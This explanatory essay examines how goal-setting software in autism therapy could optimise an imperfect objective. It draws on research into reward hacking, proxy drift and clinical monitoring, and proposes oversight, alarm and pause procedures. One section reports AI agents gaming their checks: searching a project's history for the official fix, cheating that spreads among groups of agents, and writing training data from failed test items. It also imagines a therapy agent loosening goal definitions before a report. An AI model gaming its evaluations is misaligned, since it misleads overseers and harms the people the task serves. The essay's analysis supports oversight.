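Whether a goal scores positive or negative depends on values that people dispute. A parent who believes that still hands and eye contact will help Sam make friends might give each short goal +1. Six short goals would then total +6, less than the +10 from asking for a break, toothbrushing and one short goal. The six-goal plan is best only if each short goal is worth more than two points, which would make it worth more per week than asking for a break.

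### What happens when AI optimises an imperfect objective

Sam's loss in this example comes from harmful goals, but leaving things out of the objective can also cause harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that acts in a world with limited resources. People care about several features of that world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, because the robot can keep lowering it to raise a feature in its objective.

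Their example is a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the wellbeing of the community. Each of the four gets a score, and the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the same limit applies to Sam's recorded skills, rest, play and time with a sibling, and that the last three have equal scores, as high as the limit allows. As the skills score rises from 2 to 5, the total of all four scores rises from 19.0 to 20.0. The total then falls to 18.4 when skills reach 8, and to 10.0 when skills reach 10 and the other three scores are 0.

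The loss in this version comes from what the goals displace, although no goal is itself bad for Sam. This is one way to produce the surrogate paradox. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the total can fall without limit. One condition is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. Therapy software controls only part of Sam's week, so the damage it could do this way is limited.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Having people judge every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised answers against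 the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

One method was to generate many answers and keep the one that a small model scored highest. The true score, meaning the large model's, then followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones, so it measures how far the answers have moved. α and β are constants fitted to the results for each small model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Simple noise would have left the true score rising, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that the answers moved beyond the range in which the small models had learned to judge them.

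*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that fits such cases. A proxy is reasonable to begin with if it correlates with the true objective under existing practice. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy serves the true objective less well than existing practice did.

In one test, Laidlaw and colleagues simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. The true objective was the patient's health, while the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The two correlated under ordinary dosing, but when a program maximised the proxy, the health score fell from −72,600 to −599,000 (higher is better). They also show that a program which usually gives only slightly less insulin than before can leave blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Small changes to each of Sam's sessions might add up in the same way over several months.

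Goal attainment may not even meet the first part of this definition, given how weakly it tracked everyday skills in Choi and colleagues' study.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have confirmed that true performance can rise and then fall, but have also found other patterns. In the experiment most like a therapy plan, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained language models on medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to mark each answer against a checklist of written criteria. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one also marked answers to a separate set of questions.

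Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last third of training, while the weaker judge's climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues point to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy on every question with the same shortcut. Goals such as "follows instructions", which could appear in almost any child's plan, may have the same weakness.

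In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, true performance did not visibly rise at first. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, the answers contained more citations and legal jargon but were right much less often.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for several common ways of selecting answers, results can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline immediately. The pattern depends on where the proxy's errors lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest harmless case, in which the score is too high by the same amount for every answer and so still ranks them correctly.

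### How quick goals can train the next model

Software used in a clinic also affects the records its next version learns from. Suppose analysts start by dividing teaching time equally between goals that take six weeks and goals that take two. Children then master three short goals for every long one, so 75% of the mastered goals on record are short. A simple model trained on those successes might then give 75% of teaching time to short goals.

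| Who sets the timetable | Teaching time spent on short goals | Share of mastered goals that are short |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50% | 75% |
| First model | 75% | 90% |
| Second model | 90% | 96% |
| Third model | 96% | 99% |

This can happen even if nobody prefers short goals. The pattern would be less regular in a real clinic, and the clinic's analysts would presumably object well before the third model. But the average number of mastered goals would rise with each model, so anyone who judged the software by that average would think it was improving.

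The error also becomes harder to detect from the records. Because so few children work on long goals, the third model has little evidence that a child like Sam can learn to ask for a break. Technicians also get less practice teaching these goals, so children may take longer to master them, which would make the model's low predictions come true.

Retraining can help if it brings in new information about the true objective. Gao and colleagues estimate from their reinforcement learning results that collecting fresh judgements in k rounds would raise the final true score by βd log k but would not remove the loss from noise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows the decline but helps less with each round. The clinic in the example would not get this benefit, because its new data contain only goal counts and no judgements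 about how the children are doing.

If a clinic noticed the problem and stopped counting two-week goals, software that still maximised the count could switch to goals that take 15 days. Wahi distinguishes this pattern, in which people repair the measure and the system adapts to the repair, from adaptation to a fixed measure. A defence against one may not work against the other.

### Drift without a clever system, and gaming by a capable one

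Most of these failures can happen even if the software doesn't understand how it is scored. Wahi points out that a process that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep results that were scored too high by mistake. Sorting the goals in a spreadsheet by how many weeks they take would also have put Sam's six short ones first.

Wahi also describes a system in ordinary use in which revised instructions raised the share of an AI's explanations that passed an AI judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The explanations now used wording that the judge tended to pass, but the system identified defects no more precisely. Software that drafts goals could similarly start using the wording that an insurer's reviewers tend to approve.

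A capable agent could also look for ways to change the test. An agent that writes Sam's goals, schedules the sessions, drafts the notes and marks goals as mastered could loosen a definition or put a failing goal on hold the week before a report is due. Kiwi, the robot that taught maths games, and ASDAgent, which imitates a therapist, had no such control over a child's records. Current evidence of agents exploiting checks on their work comes mainly from programming and AI research tasks.

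In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models problems in an environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix, instead of working them out. Most of these attempts were on the hardest problems. In a clinic, the risk of similar shortcuts would probably be greatest for the goals that a child finds hardest to reach through honest teaching.

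*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports causal evidence from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that cheating can emerge in groups of agents and spread among them. The agents worked on problems that included one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail, and their instructions forbade them to bypass the tests. If several agents shared a clinic's records, one accepted shortcut could become normal practice.

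Other tests are more reassuring. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports attempts to exploit the scoring in only 38 of 2,912 long engineering trials, or 1.3%. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code.

Whether an agent cheats may depend as much on the opportunity a task gives it as on the agent itself. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent cheated on a set of competition maths problems, but reviewers flagged most runs on another task. In 22 of the 24 instances of cheating by two models, the agent wrote training examples based on test items, typically after seeing which ones it had failed. A therapy agent could do much the same by finding out which pictures Sam's assessor uses and having the technician practise only those with Sam.

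### The case that the risk is overstated

People already respond to these incentives without AI. In *Evaluating self-set goals and performance feedback to increase trials completed*, behaviour technicians delivered more teaching trials per hour after setting themselves targets and seeing graphs of their performance. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* notes that US health officials stopped using patients' pain scores to set hospital payments, amid growing concern that this encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids. The gap that Sandbank and colleagues found between taught skills and broader ones also predates goal-setting software.

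Targets have also done some good. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on how New Zealand hospitals gamed a target for emergency waiting times, notes that studies of such perverse effects have found genuine improvements too. *Building less-flawed metrics* credits measurement with improving medicine and education.

These examples are a good reason not to blame software for every easy goal, but software may still add to the problem. A technician who wants a high count still sees Sam cry and may stop. An analyst who writes easy goals affects one caseload, whereas a large supplier's software update could shift hundreds of clinics in the same direction at once. One advantage of software is that an auditor can run it on a thousand invented children to see what it recommends.

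Another argument is that weak optimisation does little damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that most published examples of reward hacking are benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, catastrophe results from extraordinary competence, and that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. In the diabetes simulation, a program that Laidlaw and colleagues kept close to ordinary dosing improved the health score from −72,600 to −47,600.

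Current therapy software is far from extraordinary competence, and an analyst can usually reject its suggestions. The result also depends on which goals the software can choose from. If Sam's team had removed the six short goals, software that maximised the count would have chosen toothbrushing and asking for a break, as a careful analyst would.

This argument is persuasive about catastrophes but less so about ordinary harm. A child who spends three months learning to suppress a way of staying calm has been harmed, and a very simple program could cause that. The legal study also shows that weak optimisation does not always begin with an improvement.

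Software might also improve goal choice by making better use of data. If a clinic averaged four measurements of each gain, with independent errors, the error variance would fall to a quarter. In the earlier example, a measured gain of 4 would then imply a true gain of 3.2 instead of 2. A good forecast might also persuade a hesitant team that Sam could learn to ask for a break in six weeks, not the year they had expected.

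But a million more records of mastered goals would mostly improve predictions of mastery. To learn which goals improve children's lives, developers would need data about their lives, and a lot of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a system can gain by optimising a proxy learned from comparisons of better and worse answers. The achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

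√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the system may move from its original behaviour. If K is not the limiting factor, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. For therapy software, each comparison would have to be a judgement of which of two children was doing better, or which of two periods in one child's life was going better.

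## Limiting the software, watching for drift and stopping it

Good data on how children's lives are going will take years to collect, and clinics may use goal-setting software in the meantime. They can reduce the risk by restricting what the software changes, adding wellbeing to its objective and agreeing in advance when to stop it.

### What the software may change by itself

Sam's clinic might let the software choose the order of tasks in a session and when Sam practises. A bad choice there means an unpleasant afternoon for Sam, and the technician can reverse it the next day. Goals and weekly hours affect months of Sam's life, so the analyst and family would make those decisions. The software also would not decide how adults respond when Sam refuses, because it could otherwise raise the score by having the technician carry on.

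The software in Oralytics, a US phone app that encourages adults at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, had even less freedom. Twice a day, a reinforcement learning program decided whether to send each person a prompt, and another part of the system picked the wording at random. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) report in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the program had to keep the probability of a prompt within a set range, so it could not choose to prompt someone every time or not at all. They add that staff checked daily whether anyone was getting too many prompts or too few.

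The team has since narrowed the program's role. In a follow-up trial, a prompt goes out half the time at random and the software adapts only the timing of prompts, as Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues explain in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026).

Even if the software controls only timing, it could still drift by offering Sam practice only at easy moments. The clinic could require at least three in ten attempts to take place in class or at home, but small changes can still add up. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising a program for producing situations that are rare in ordinary practice, which catches more than penalising unusual individual choices. For Sam, that would mean comparing the whole week with one the analyst would have planned, including breaks, minutes at the table and time with other children.

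In their proof, a program must stay closer to existing practice when the proxy correlates more weakly with the true objective. In Choi and colleagues' study, meeting goals barely correlated with everyday skills. Software that optimises for goals met should therefore hardly depart from the analyst's plan, and would then have little to contribute.

### Whether clinicians overrule software

Experiments in medicine give some reason to doubt that analysts would reject the software's bad suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

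Explanations may not solve this. The same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce that drop.

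Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with behaviour analysts. An analyst who has known Sam for a year may be harder to sway than a doctor looking at a stranger's scan. But a biopsy can show that the doctor misread the scan, and the analyst has no comparable test to show that eye contact was the wrong goal.

The clinic could ask analysts to write down their own goals before they see the software's. It could also plant an occasional poor suggestion, such as a goal the family has already refused, and intercept it before it reaches a child. If analysts approve eight of 20 of these, their approval is a weak safeguard. Both precautions take some of the time the software was meant to save.

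### A weighted sum or a hard limit

The clinic could also add wellbeing to the goal count with a fixed weight, or let the software maximise the goal count but forbid any plan whose expected effect on wellbeing falls below a limit. The table shows both methods applied to Sam's 12 weeks, in which asking for a break was worth +6 for wellbeing, toothbrushing +3, and each of the six quick goals −1 or −2.

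| What the software maximises | Goals mastered | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Goals alone | 6 | −9 |
| Goals + 0.15 × wellbeing | 5 | −2 |
| Goals + 0.5 × wellbeing | 3 | +8 |
| Goals + 2 × wellbeing | 2 | +9 |
| Goals, if total wellbeing is at least 0 | 4 | 0 to +3 |
| Goals, if total wellbeing is at least +5 | 3 | +7 or +8 |
| Goals, if no single goal lowers wellbeing | 2 | +9 |

Requiring a total of at least zero prevents net harm but leaves Sam far below the best plan's +9. Twenty-one different plans reach four goals within that limit, and nothing in the software's objective favours the only one worth +3. A limit on the total also allows the benefit of one goal to offset the harm from others. For example, learning to ask for a break, at +6, offsets the harm from all three still-hands goals. A limit on each goal prevents this.

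A weight of 0.5 does better here than a limit of zero, but the clinic could only know that if it already knew the values of the goals. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are often the wrong choice for requirements that nobody should trade away. In their example, a language model must never produce unsafe answers, but training with a fixed penalty may allow a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers.

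Finding a suitable weight can also take many attempts. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. Every fixed weight they tried either broke that limit or overshot it at a cost in accuracy. A method that adjusts the weight during training landed on the target across a wide range of settings. After each step, it updates the weight λ like this:

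new λ = max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

Here g is the measured quantity, ε is the limit and η controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is two distressed sessions a month. If the current plan produces five, the weight on distress rises. If it produces none, the weight falls and the software can prioritise goals again.

Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability matters most for a clinic. A parent can check whether the software kept to a limit of two distressed sessions a month, and would notice if somebody raised the limit to four. Lowering the weight on distress from 0.5 to 0.15 also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

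*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an emotional-support system whose reward included a penalty for unsafe responses to people at high risk. The trained system assigned a higher value to safe responses than to unsafe ones in 90.8% of high-risk cases, and the researchers acknowledge that some people could still get an unsafe one. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) describes a simulation of sepsis treatment that instead set a limit on lactate, a blood marker that rises when too little blood reaches the tissues. It reports that the limit stopped the program from pursuing short-term reward by making patients unstable, without making treatment less effective.

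However, limits depend on good estimates. Suppose the clinic rates each of Sam's quick goals one point too high. With a limit of zero on the total, the software could choose toothbrushing and four quick goals. The plan would appear to meet the limit but would lower Sam's wellbeing by two to four points. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a limit which holds on training data may not hold on new data. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints just replace the difficulty of designing a reward with the difficulty of specifying the constraints. That is true, but a clinic may find it easier to agree that Sam shouldn't cry in more than two sessions a month than to agree how many mastered goals a session of crying is worth.

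### The cost of a prompt in Oralytics

Oralytics used a weighted sum, with a cost for burdening the user. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the formula:

R = Q − C, where Q = min(B − P, 180)

R is the reward. B is the number of seconds the person brushes, and P is the number spent pressing too hard. The cap of 180 seconds gives the program no reason to encourage excessive brushing. C is the cost of sending a prompt, and is zero if the program sends none. The 2022 design planned these costs:

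- 100 if the person has recently averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing and received prompts more than about half the time
- a further 100 if the person has received prompts more than about 80% of the time, however well they brush

The averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. Suppose two people have received prompts 60% of the time, and each now brushes well for 120 seconds after another prompt. The program scores the full 120 for the person who usually manages 60 seconds, but only 20 for the person who usually manages 115. In the second case, it would have scored higher by not sending the prompt, unless the prompt added more than 100 seconds.

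The researchers tested different penalties in the reward, using simulations based on 13 people's brushing records. A reward with no penalty did worst at all three levels of habituation (how strongly people stop responding after too many prompts). But the simulated people became less responsive under the same conditions that triggered the penalty, so the test favoured rewards that included one.

The real trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 adults, each taking part for 70 days. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the program had learned anything. For each of 16 situations, they simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference there, and compared the results with those from the real trial. The program had learned that prompts helped in the evening when people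 had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts didn't help in the morning when people were already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. What it appeared to have learned about poor brushers in the morning was probably due to chance.

Everyone in the trial used the program, so these results don't show whether it improved brushing overall or whether the cost term spared people annoyance. A randomised trial with 230 adults, in which only one group receives the coaching, is due to finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

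The first trial also had a timing problem that a well-designed reward could not fix. It scheduled prompts based on when people said they usually brushed, but Gullapalli and colleagues found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. Among the first 20 people to finish the follow-up trial, the adaptive times fell within the three hours before brushing 59% of the time, compared with 49% for the times people had given. These results don't yet show that better timing leads to cleaner teeth.

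A similar reward for Sam would need penalties for distress and refusals as well as for the amount of practice. Sam can't leave therapy as easily as an adult can silence an app they dislike.

### Checks for faults and checks for drift

Software can break down without drifting, and teams need to look for both problems. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the alarms in Oralytics and in MiWaves, an app for young adults who use cannabis. Red alarms concern problems that could harm participants or ruin the data, such as far too many prompts. Yellow alarms mean the program can't learn or make decisions properly. Green alarms mark events that staff must document for later analysis.

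The checks for too many or too few prompts never found a problem in either trial, but other checks did. On the first day of MiWaves, the program had an outdated list of participants and gave one person a decision meant for another. The team fixed this within a day.

These alarms mainly detect technical failures. The MiWaves program was rewarded when people engaged with the app and its prompts, so every technical check could pass while those people used as much cannabis as before. Detecting that kind of drift requires measuring what the software is supposed to improve.

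Sam's held-out measures (the weekly phone call and the happiness checks outside therapy) stay useful only while nobody uses them to select the software. If the supplier tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best held-out results, it has begun to optimise those measures too.

The clinic should also test Sam's skills with new people in new places. Once a month, an adult who has never taught Sam could set a slightly difficult task in an unfamiliar room, with the speech device in a bag. Suppose Sam asks for a break in 95% of attempts in therapy but in only four out of ten during these tests. With ten attempts, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the clinic should combine several months of results before deciding that the gap has changed. A steady gap may mean that Sam doesn't yet use the skill outside therapy, while a widening gap suggests that the software is improving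 performance only in the conditions where it is used.

Video can show what the data sheet omits. Somebody outside the team would pick sessions at random, and reviewers would watch them without knowing the scores or whether the software had planned the session. They would count refusals and unrecorded help, and note how the adult responded. If adults ignore a refusal in 5% of sessions, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of those sessions, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Filming needs the family's permission, and Sam may dislike the camera. Technicians may also behave better when they know it is on.

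The clinic can't tell from these checks whether the software caused a change, since Sam may be miserable because of a new classroom. To find out, it needs a randomised comparison with ordinary planning, which for effects on wellbeing usually means joining a larger trial. Smaller decisions are easier to test. Oralytics randomised each decision to send a prompt, so researchers can compare thousands of moments with and without prompts in the same people. Sam's clinic could toss a coin before each session to decide whether the software or the analyst sets the order of tasks. This works only for effects that fade by the next session, so the clinic can't use it to test the choice of goals.

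### When a fall in happiness should raise an alarm

Suppose Sam seems happy in 40% of observed intervals before the software starts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between sessions. The clinic checks the average of every nine sessions. If sessions are independent, the standard error of that average is 10/√9, or 3.3 points. An alarm set two standard errors below the baseline goes off at 40 − 6.7 = 33.3%.

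If nothing has changed and the averages follow a bell curve, each check has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. Over 12 checks, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹² ≈ 24%

The clinic therefore needs to check again before making a major change. It could wait for the next nine sessions and act only if their average is also low, say below 36.7%.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in 12 checks | Chance of catching a fall to 30% at a given check |
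|---|---|---|
| Act on the first alarm | 24% | 84% |
| Act if the next nine sessions confirm it | About 4% | 82%, after the second look |

The second look removes most false alarms and misses few large falls, but with three sessions a week, the clinic would act after six weeks instead of three. Smaller falls are also much harder to catch. If Sam's true average drops to 35%, the first alarm has only a 31% chance of going off at any one check.

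The calculation understates the chance of a false alarm because a cold or a bad week at school can affect several sessions in a row. If results from consecutive sessions have a correlation of 0.3, which fades as sessions get further apart, the chance of a false first alarm in 12 checks rises to roughly 55%. The clinic should estimate the correlation from its own baseline records before choosing a threshold.

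Staff who get too many false alarms can also start to ignore real ones. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

An injury, intense distress or a technician repeatedly ignoring Sam's refusals is reason enough to stop the same day, without waiting for an average. Trella and colleagues note that staff can recognise an excessive weekly number of prompts only at the end of the week, too late to prevent the burden.

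### What to do after an alarm

Once the second look confirms a fall, or straight away after a serious event, the clinic would take these steps:

1. Pause the software's control over Sam's sessions. Any technician or parent can do this without the supplier's approval.
2. Return to the last plan that the family and analyst accepted, leaving out anything that might have caused the problem.
3. Ask Sam, using the picture cards and a choice between versions of the session, and ask the people who know Sam well.
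4. Review every goal, including those Sam has been mastering quickly, and look for other causes such as pain or poor sleep.
5. Record what happened, who decided what and why, and what would have to change before the software resumes.

Oralytics shows why the second step should be prepared in advance. The learning program went down in November 2023 and again in January 2024, affecting 23 and 24 participants respectively. Their phones used the last stored schedule, so people still received prompts. If the system failed to build a schedule, it decided whether to send each prompt at random, with even odds. That is reasonable for a harmless phone message but would be a poor way to choose Sam's goals. Sam's fallback plan also has to be kept up to date, because a plan from last spring might include a task Sam now dreads.

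With a written record, people can investigate problems later. The Oralytics team saved the program's decisions, the probabilities behind them and each version of the software. Without similar records, Sam's clinic might know that Sam became unhappy in May but not that an update in April had changed the timing of practice.

### When stopping does more harm than good

Stopping the software can hurt Sam too if it was helping. Perhaps it had found the moments when Sam learns best, and without it Sam takes eight weeks instead of six to learn to ask for a break. Sam would then spend two more weeks being overwhelmed with no good way to say so. A sudden change of routine may also upset Sam.

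Whether to pause the software depends on how likely the problem is to be real. Suppose the software has made one child in 100 much less happy, with a fall from 40% to 30%, and has not affected the rest. About 27% of first alarms would be real, compared with about 70% of alarms confirmed by a second look. If a needless pause lowers a child's wellbeing by one point and leaving harmful software running lowers it by three, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem exceeds 25%, so a first alarm would just justify it. If a needless pause lowers wellbeing by six points, the chance would have to exceed 67%, and the clinic should wait for the second look.

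The clinic can limit the disruption by pausing only the software while the analyst continues the therapy. Sam should keep the speech device throughout, even if the software chose it, because Sam needs it to tell people what is wrong.

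## What payers, professional bodies and regulators check

Sam's clinic has to satisfy whoever pays for the therapy, however carefully it watches its software. The payer decides what counts as progress, which influences the measures that the clinic tries to raise and that any software it buys will optimise.

### What an insurer needs to see

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's *Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA)* (2025) lists the insurer's criteria for renewing therapy. The provider has to document progress towards each goal, including the "rate and percentage of mastered programs", and changes on standardised tests. Skills should also last and carry over to the home and community, which gives some protection against skills that the person shows only in the therapy room. If six months pass without adequate progress, the provider has to look for the reasons and change the treatment.

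Meeting the goals can also end a child's funding. The provider must then either set new goals, tied to symptoms that still limit the child's life, or plan a move to less intensive help. For a clinic that wants a renewal, the safest record therefore shows a child who keeps improving and always has more to learn. That record may be accurate, since most five-year-olds fit the description, but a steady supply of small goals would produce the same one.

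The insurer also asks for an explanation if a family uses less than 80% of the authorised hours over two weeks. Suppose Sam is authorised for 15 hours a week and skips one four-hour session each week to go swimming. Over two weeks, Sam uses 22 of 30 hours, or 73%, and the clinic has to treat swimming as a barrier to therapy.

Quality of life has a minor place in these criteria. The provider must use at least one of ten listed tools to decide how intensive the therapy should be. One is the CFQL-2, the quality-of-life questionnaire that Forta used. Another is a scale of repetitive behaviour, so a clinic could meet the requirement without asking about quality of life. The criteria list psychological wellbeing among the reasons for ending therapy but don't specify how to measure it.

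Other insurers have similar rules. The National Academies reviewed six insurers' published criteria and found that they generally called for individual goals based on a person's deficits and periodic review of those goals.

Auditors may read a clinic's records too. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published one audit titled *Colorado Made at Least $77.8 Million in Improper Fee-for-Service Medicaid Payments*. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. An improper payment is one that broke the rules, for example because of fraud or inadequate paperwork. Software that writes tidy notes would help a clinic pass such an audit, whether or not the sessions benefited the child.

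### From paying for hours to paying for results

Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program spent $1.94 billion on ABA in 2021 and $10.1 billion in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Medicaid and CHIP Paid $10.1 Billion for ABA Services in 2025* (2026). The number of autistic children receiving ABA grew 189% over the same period, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Spending per child therefore rose by roughly 80%, assuming that people without an autism diagnosis account for little of the total. The figures don't show how much of that rise came from more hours of therapy and how much from higher prices.

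Brown University's *Private equity firms acquired more than 500 autism centers in past decade* (2026) describes a study that identified 574 centres acquired by these firms, concentrated in states with more diagnoses and fewer limits on insurance cover. Feldscher drew on the September article that quoted Ne'eman, which was about private equity's profits from autism therapy and appeared in The 74, an education news site. In November, The Wall Street Journal's *Parents Are ‘Flying Blind’ in an Exploding Autism-Therapy Industry* (2026) described ABA as the default treatment for autistic children, with uneven quality and little guidance for parents.

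An earlier analysis by the same newspaper, summarised by EconoTimes, compared the 2024 Medicaid bills of five chains backed by private equity with those of local providers. Together, the chains billed 29% more hours per patient each week. Four of the five billed more than their local rivals, and one billed less. The four said their patients had different needs, which is possible, since billing records contain little about how much help a child needs.

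Some practices reported at individual clinics are harder to explain by need. Longreads (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Compleat Kidz, a North Carolina chain, for which reporters spoke to 14 former employees. Staff reportedly woke children from naps after seven minutes to maximise billable hours. A payment rule that covered therapy but not sleep was enough to create this incentive without any software.

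The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid, responded in August with its *Applied Behavior Analysis Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit suggests that states set thresholds for prior approval, track clinical outcomes and limit how long care lasts, according to Hooper Lundy's *CMS Releases Toolkit to Assist States in Protecting Integrity of Autism Care* (2026). It also advises states to check whether an intensive schedule leaves a child time for school, rest and family. The toolkit creates no new federal requirements, as Holland & Knight point out, though states may change their own rules in response.

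Witchey (2026), who leads a trade group for insurers, argues in *Autism Care Should be Measured by Outcomes, Not Hours* that payers should judge ABA by its results. Witchey cites an analysis of 144 studies that found little evidence that more intensive intervention brings greater benefit. That is a strong argument against paying for hours regardless of need. But payers would still have to choose which results to count, and the results they already receive are mastered goals.

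If an insurer paid Sam's clinic $1,000 for each mastered goal, the clinic would earn $6,000 from the six quick goals in the earlier 12-week example, which would lower Sam's wellbeing by nine points. It would earn only $2,000 for teaching toothbrushing and asking for a break, which would raise Sam's wellbeing by nine points. Paying by the hour at least gives the clinic no reason to prefer the quick goals.

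### TRICARE and the test that showed little change

One payer, TRICARE, did look beyond goal records. This health programme for US military families covers ABA only through the Comprehensive Autism Care Demonstration, a temporary scheme that began in 2014. The Defense Health Agency, which runs TRICARE, had not accepted ABA as proven medical care and wanted more evidence.

The agency relied mainly on the Pervasive Developmental Disorder Behavior Inventory (PDDBI), a questionnaire about autistic behaviour and social communication. The Defense Department told Congress that many participants' symptoms had stayed the same or worsened after ABA. In 2020 it concluded that the scheme and its delivery of ABA were "not working for most TRICARE beneficiaries".

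Researchers, including one of the PDDBI's developers, disputed this. According to the National Academies, the main objections were that the analyses used a single composite score from parents, had no comparison group and ignored each child's individual goals. The analyses also took little account of other influences on the scores, such as a change of medicine or a move to a new base.

The most important limitation of the TRICARE figures is that they have no comparison group. Suppose ten in every 100 children improve during therapy. The therapy helped six of those ten if four would have improved anyway, and none if all ten would have. Some children might also have lost skills without therapy, in which case an unchanged score would be a success. The figures are compatible with all of these possibilities.

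A broad score can also hide a change that matters. Suppose a questionnaire has 50 items, each rated from 0 to 3. Sam learns to ask for a break and stops screaming at hard tasks, so two items improve by two points each. Sam's days become much easier, but the average score changes by only 0.08, which an analyst could easily class as little change.

These objections show that the data could not settle whether the children benefited, and the agency itself advised caution in interpreting them. It nevertheless tightened the rules in 2021. Families had to complete the PDDBI, two other questionnaires on autism and everyday skills, and a test of parental stress at set intervals, or their child could lose access to therapy. Parents told the National Academies that the stress test was invasive and added nothing to treatment planning.

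The rules also limited TRICARE's payment to goals that addressed the core symptoms of autism, and they expressly excluded activities of daily living. Toothbrushing, which was on Sam's original list, would therefore have been ineligible. The goals of still hands and eye contact could have qualified, because clinicians use repetitive movements and unusual eye contact to diagnose autism. Even without software, the payer's definition favoured the two goals that Sam's team had the best reasons to drop.

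Another rule required clinics to bill for parent training at least six times in six months. The committee doubted that billing codes were a good measure of parents' involvement. A clinic could meet the target by billing for six sessions without teaching the parents anything.

### The National Academies' verdict

The National Academies judged the evidence for ABA strong and found that it met the Defense Department's own standard. They based that judgement on 37 controlled trials of programmes that ran for more than ten hours a week for at least six months. The gains in IQ and adaptive behaviour were for ages two to nine. Results for communication, language and daily living were positive but less robust. The committee also found benefits from narrower ABA techniques across a wider range of ages.

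Only four of the 37 trials were randomised. In the others, families who got more therapy may have differed from those who got less in ways that also affected the results. The committee gave weight to how often similar findings recurred. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it would not remove a bias that the trials share.

The verdict also covers only part of what the committee counted as a health outcome. The committee included psychological wellbeing and quality of life, with better sleep and less anxiety or depression as examples, but trials of IQ and adaptive behaviour don't measure these.

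The committee recommended that TRICARE cover ABA as an ordinary benefit, allow goals for daily living and immediately stop the compulsory tests. It also wanted an independent council of families, providers, doctors and researchers to monitor quality. The committee wanted the council to have expertise in autistic people's lived experience, but did not reserve a seat for an organisation of autistic people.

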